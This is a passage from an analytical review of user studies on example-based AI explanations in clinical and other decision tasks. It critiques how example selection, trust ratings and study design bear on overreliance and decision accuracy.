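In some tests, the model is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge eight patients from a description and a photograph of the throat. For the first four patients, they had the Centor score, an established checklist of symptoms. For the other four, they had advice from a mock AI system. The advice came with figures on the system's accuracy, feature scores for signs such as redness and pus, or four example cases.

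| Support for the AI's advice | Patients with strep judged correctly | Patients without strep judged correctly | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| Feature scores | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| Examples | 62% | 90% | 76% |

The AI's advice was right for all four patients, so agreement with it was the same as accuracy. Clinicians agreed significantly more often when shown examples than when shown feature scores, but the difference between showing examples and showing accuracy figures was not significant. Almost all the advantage of examples came from the patients without strep, and each clinician saw only two of those.

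A test like this measures only the first half of the formula. Format X would beat format Y by 95 to 85 per cent, and a format that persuaded people to accept any advice would score 100. This is a concern here because of how the examples were chosen. Two of the four resembled the patient and had the diagnosis the AI recommended. The other two had the opposite diagnosis, but the researchers didn't choose them for similarity and used the same pair each time. Most patients would therefore look more like the examples that supported the advice, and the display would probably have made wrong advice look better too.

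The paper's main claim, that AI support beats the Centor score, has different weaknesses. With the score, clinicians recognised only 10 per cent of the strep cases, but the screen showed a likelihood of 11 to 17 per cent for the patients with strep, which clinicians could sensibly read as "probably not". Clinicians also saw different patients with the score than with the AI, and they all used the score first. No group saw the AI's advice alone, so the study can't show how much the examples added.

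*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that did include wrong advice. Forty-five people without diabetes imagined that they had it and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on facts such as planned exercise, alcohol and hours of sleep. In 18 practice rounds, they learned after each decision whether it was correct. The system's advice was right in 12 of these rounds. They then made 30 more decisions, and the system was again right two thirds of the time. One group saw no explanations, another saw rules, and the third saw pairs of examples.

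People followed the advice significantly more often with either kind of explanation than with none, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The increase was strongly significant for examples (p < 0.001) but only just reached significance for rules (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time.

Van der Waa's team concluded that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. However, they counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right advice from wrong. The missing figure can still be worked out, because there were only two possible decisions. Let R be the share of right advice that people follow and W the share of wrong advice. With two thirds of the advice right:

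following = (2R + W) / 3

accuracy = (2R + 1 − W) / 3

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

W = (1 + 3 × (following − accuracy)) / 2

If an explanation increases how often people follow the AI's advice by more than it increases their accuracy, they must be following more of the wrong advice. For example, if following rose by 20 points and accuracy by 4, the rate of following wrong advice would rise by 24 points and the rate of following right advice by 18. The experiment found a clear rise in following and only a small, uncertain rise in accuracy, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

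The examples themselves could explain the result. The first example in each pair described a similar earlier occasion on which the system had given the same advice and been correct. The second described an occasion on which it had given the opposite advice and also been correct. These outcomes were true labels in a sense, but the selection excluded any that could count against the system, which was wrong a third of the time. The researchers expected such examples to be persuasive because they illustrate good past performance, and participants later described them as inspiring trust.

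### Ratings of trust and clarity

Asking people whether they trust a system or find its explanations clear is much easier than measuring their decisions, but their answers often don't match what they decide. In the strep study, when the AI's advice came with feature scores or accuracy figures, clinicians reported trusting the AI less than the Centor score, yet they agreed with the AI far more. In the insulin experiment, people rated how well they could tell when the advice was correct. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with their accuracy, which is not distinguishable from zero.

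*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment with three groups. As in the procedure above, one group (18 people) had no AI help and another (19 people) saw only recommendations. The third (65 people) saw recommendations with explanations. People who saw explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those who did not. They saw both deductive explanations, which give a general reason, and inductive ones, which give examples. Sixty-three per cent preferred the AI that gave deductive explanations. Neither this preference nor the combined accuracy shows which kind helped people decide, so the preference alone does not justify dropping the examples.

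Low ratings can even be a good sign when a system is often wrong. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson showed 89 people predictions about whether drinkers leaving a pub were over the legal limit for driving. The system predicted the same result as for the most similar drinker in its records, and about half of the 12 predictions were wrong. As an explanation, participants saw that similar drinker alone, with a summary of the similarities, or with the most similar drinker on the other side of the limit. Compared with showing the nearest drinker alone, adding the contrasting drinker made people find the explanation about 0.3 points less convincing on a scale from 1 to 5 and trust the system about 0.26 points less.

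These lower ratings may not be a disadvantage of contrasting cases, although the researchers treat them as one. The prediction in this system comes from the nearest drinker, so that drinker always agrees with it, and only the contrasting case can count against it. When half the predictions are wrong, people ought to find them less convincing. The published comparison of the formats doesn't show whether the drop occurred mostly on wrong predictions, where it would be useful, or on right ones, where it would be harmful. Gates and colleagues cite an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues in which contrasting cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

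Interviews can reveal problems that ratings and accuracy would not explain. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (2023), Anjara, Janik and colleagues asked ten oncologists at a Madrid hospital to talk through two screens from a system that predicts whether lung cancer will return. For the first patient, they saw the risk of relapse, 61 per cent, and then the same score with "influential examples", which were patients from the training set. Seven said the examples confused or misled them, and only three understood what the examples were for.

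Some of the confusion was about what the model had done. One oncologist asked whether the system had compared the patient with only the two people on the screen, and said that such a small sample could not support a prediction. Others wanted to know which attributes mattered, since the screen listed important and trivial ones together. A better display could fix these problems by stating how many patients the model had learned from and reporting outcomes for a larger group of similar patients.

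Another complaint was that one of the example patients had received a different treatment and operation, so the comparison made no sense. Anjara and colleagues list this under doubts about the system's credibility, but it may have been a sound reason to doubt the prediction. The model was right for only 68 per cent of 200 held-out patients. The oncologists made no decisions that the researchers could score, so the study can't show whether these doubts were justified.

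Ratings also depend on when researchers collect them. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had people play patients whose AI doctor starts with a plausible but wrong diagnosis and later corrects it. Examples and pictures combined with reasons raised satisfaction mainly around the time of the correction. Higher satisfaction at that point is not evidence that patients would make better choices.

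### A review of medical imaging studies

The review by Ud Din and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of explanations for clinicians, covering research up to November 2025. Its 11 studies of example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results. Far more studies, 37, covered methods that highlight parts of an image. Clinicians often liked these highlights, but in the more rigorous experiments the highlights seldom made them more accurate.

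The finding is weaker evidence about past cases than it seems. The review's list of example-based methods includes counterfactuals, influence functions and two kinds of prototype, but not similar past cases. Counterfactuals are the largest group, with five studies. One of these, by Mertes and colleagues, is treated in the review as its strongest evidence. It used program-generated images, which its 118 participants rated above two kinds of highlighting for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Generated images have no true labels, so the study can't show whether labelled cases help.

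Those 118 people were not clinicians either. The review acknowledges this but still counts them among its 861 clinicians, about 14 per cent of the total.

The review also groups one study in a way that favours examples. Gallée and colleagues found that explanations based on prototypes and on scores for visible attributes made six clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The review's table lists the prototype method as example-based, but its text presents the result as evidence against highlighting methods. Counting the study under examples would make the results for examples less consistent.

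Two studies by Cabitza and colleagues are more relevant to someone choosing past cases. In the first, from 2024, 16 clinicians saw similar cases rather than highlighted images, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. According to the review, the effect was significant and specialists benefited most. The gain is still only about two more correct decisions in every hundred. An average gain can also combine higher accuracy when the AI is wrong with lower accuracy when it is right, as in the bird study with PCNN.

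In the second study, from 2025, ten clinicians used a "judicial" protocol, which showed them explanations for and against a diagnosis. The protocol made them more accurate than a display that gave a single prediction did, and it brought their trust closer to the system's actual reliability. The review classes the protocol under counterfactuals, although its distinctive feature is that it presents both sides. Those explanations could use any kind of evidence, so the result doesn't show that similar cases are the best choice.

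Both results matter because so few studies look at overreliance at all. Only 6 of the 51 tested explicitly whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions:

| What the studies measured | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 91% |
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust | 33 | 73% |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 68% |
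| Protection against wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The two positive results in the last row come from the two studies by Cabitza's team, which together involved at most 26 clinicians. Under the review's rules, a study with fewer than 20 clinicians can't get the best rating for risk of bias. In another of the six studies, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of predictions, even on cases that the researchers had included because the model got them wrong.

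The review suggests that examples help because clinicians have to compare cases actively instead of glancing at a highlighted region. This is plausible and fits the judicial protocol well. But comparing cases is likely to protect people from accepting wrong predictions only when at least some of the examples could support a class other than the predicted one.

### The information in an explanation and what people gain from it

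An explanation can fail because it contains nothing useful, because people already know what it contains, or because they don't manage to use it. A test of accuracy alone can't tell these apart. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to do so, based on decision theory. (This is a different Guo from the author of *Hard or Mislabeled?*.) They start from the standard definition of the value of information:

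value = best expected score with the information − best expected score without it

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5. If 30 per cent of patients have the disease, a doctor who knows only that rate should order no biopsies, because the average score would be 0.5, compared with 0.3 for ordering one for everybody.

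Now suppose that similar past cases identify a fifth of the patients as a group in which 70 per cent have the disease, compared with 20 per cent of the other patients. The doctor does best by ordering biopsies only for the first group. The expected score is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54, which is 0.04 higher than the 0.5 from ordering no biopsies. With perfect knowledge, the expected score would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so no information could add more than 0.15. If only 45 per cent of the first group had the disease, the examples would add nothing, because the doctor would still order no biopsies.

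Guo and colleagues measure three things in this way: how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from everything known about the case, how much of that gain people's own decisions don't already capture, and how much people actually improve when they get the explanation. They also calculate how much of the first two an explanation provides by itself.

They prove that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction is of no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such a decision-maker knows how likely each true label is for any given input, so a neighbour's label adds no information. A real user doesn't know these probabilities, and the labels of similar cases are one way to learn them. The proof is therefore compatible with the argument that labelled neighbours add something that the model's output lacks.

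The researchers applied the method to chest X-rays and patient records. They compared two kinds of example, the nearest case with the same prediction and the nearest case with a different one, with feature scores from LIME and SHAP. Alone, the examples carried more information about the disease than the feature scores. But none of the four added much to what the doctors' decisions already captured. Those decisions are only approximate, because a program inferred them from written radiology reports. Examples can therefore be more informative than feature scores and still be of little use to a specialist.

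They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. Two similar reviews, or highlighting based on LIME, contained roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the total value available in this task. Compared with people who saw no explanation, accuracy rose as follows:

| What people saw | Gain in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Highlighting based on LIME | 10 points (7 to 13) |
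| Two similar reviews | 8 points (4 to 11) |
| Highlighting of random words | 7 points (3 to 10) |

Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, but it helped almost as much as the similar reviews. People may have read more carefully because the screen showed something extra. The 8-point gain is therefore not good evidence that people learned anything from the similar reviews, which is why the procedure needs a group that sees random cases.

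The result was different in a second experiment, in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about 2 percentage points. The reanalysis found that these explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgments captured. The researchers point out that a pilot study without any explanations would have been enough to predict this.

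A developer can run a similar pilot for labelled examples. A group of users first judges held-out cases with only the model's prediction. The developer then fits a simple model that uses their decisions to estimate how likely each prediction is to be right, and checks whether adding the neighbours' true labels improves the estimate. If the labels don't improve it, people have nothing to gain from them directly, and a larger experiment would probably waste money. If they do, a larger experiment can show how much of the possible gain people achieve.

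### Why the results conflict

Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis from 2024 which found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI. An average over such different displays and tasks says little about any one of them. Four experiments with examples show how much the conditions vary:

| Experiment | Predictions right in the test | Could the examples count against a prediction? | Result |
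|---|---|---|---|
| Strep throat | 100% | Hardly, since the opposing cases were not similar | More agreement than with feature scores |
| Insulin doses | 67% | Hardly, since both examples showed the system being right | More advice followed, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Incomes and biographies | 62.5% | Yes, through the model's mistakes on similar cases | Fewer wrong predictions accepted than with feature scores |
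| Birds, with PCNN | 50% | Yes, through images of other species | More wrong predictions rejected, but more right ones too |

The selection of examples explains much of this. When nearly all the examples supported the system's predictions, people accepted them more often, which looks like success if the system is always right but like overreliance if it is sometimes wrong. Users in the bird study by Taesiri and colleagues also accepted most wrong predictions. When examples could contradict the system, people rejected more of its wrong predictions. The studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that the selection of examples made the difference, but it is what we would expect from the argument about filtered labels.

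The task determines how much people have to gain. In the reanalysis, people without explanations were poor at spotting fake reviews, and every addition helped them. No addition helped them tell positive reviews from negative ones, which they could already do. Examples can also be easier to use when the answer is a number. Someone estimating the price of a house can start from the known price of a similar one, as in *Comparables XAI*, whereas a user with two conflicting class labels has to decide which to believe.

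Expertise can make examples more useful or less useful. The oncologist who rejected a comparison because the treatments differed used knowledge that laypeople lack, so specialists may be better at noticing when an example is irrelevant. But specialists also know more to begin with, so they have less to learn from examples. The people who benefit most may be those, such as trainee radiologists, who can judge whether two cases are alike but don't yet know what usually happens in such cases. The evidence doesn't settle this. Specialists gained most in the first Cabitza study, and the participants Chen and colleagues tested on incomes and biographies had unusual experience of machine learning but no special knowledge of the tasks.

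The effect of visible labels is the hardest to assess because none of these experiments compared the same examples with and without their labels.

Measuring this effect would take a fairly large study. Suppose people reject 35 per cent of wrong predictions when they see similar cases without labels, and 45 per cent when they also see the labels. A study would need about 370 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. With ten such decisions per person and the correlation assumed earlier, that is about 70 people per group. A study of this size is practical with volunteers from the public, but the medical imaging studies in the review had a median of ten participants.
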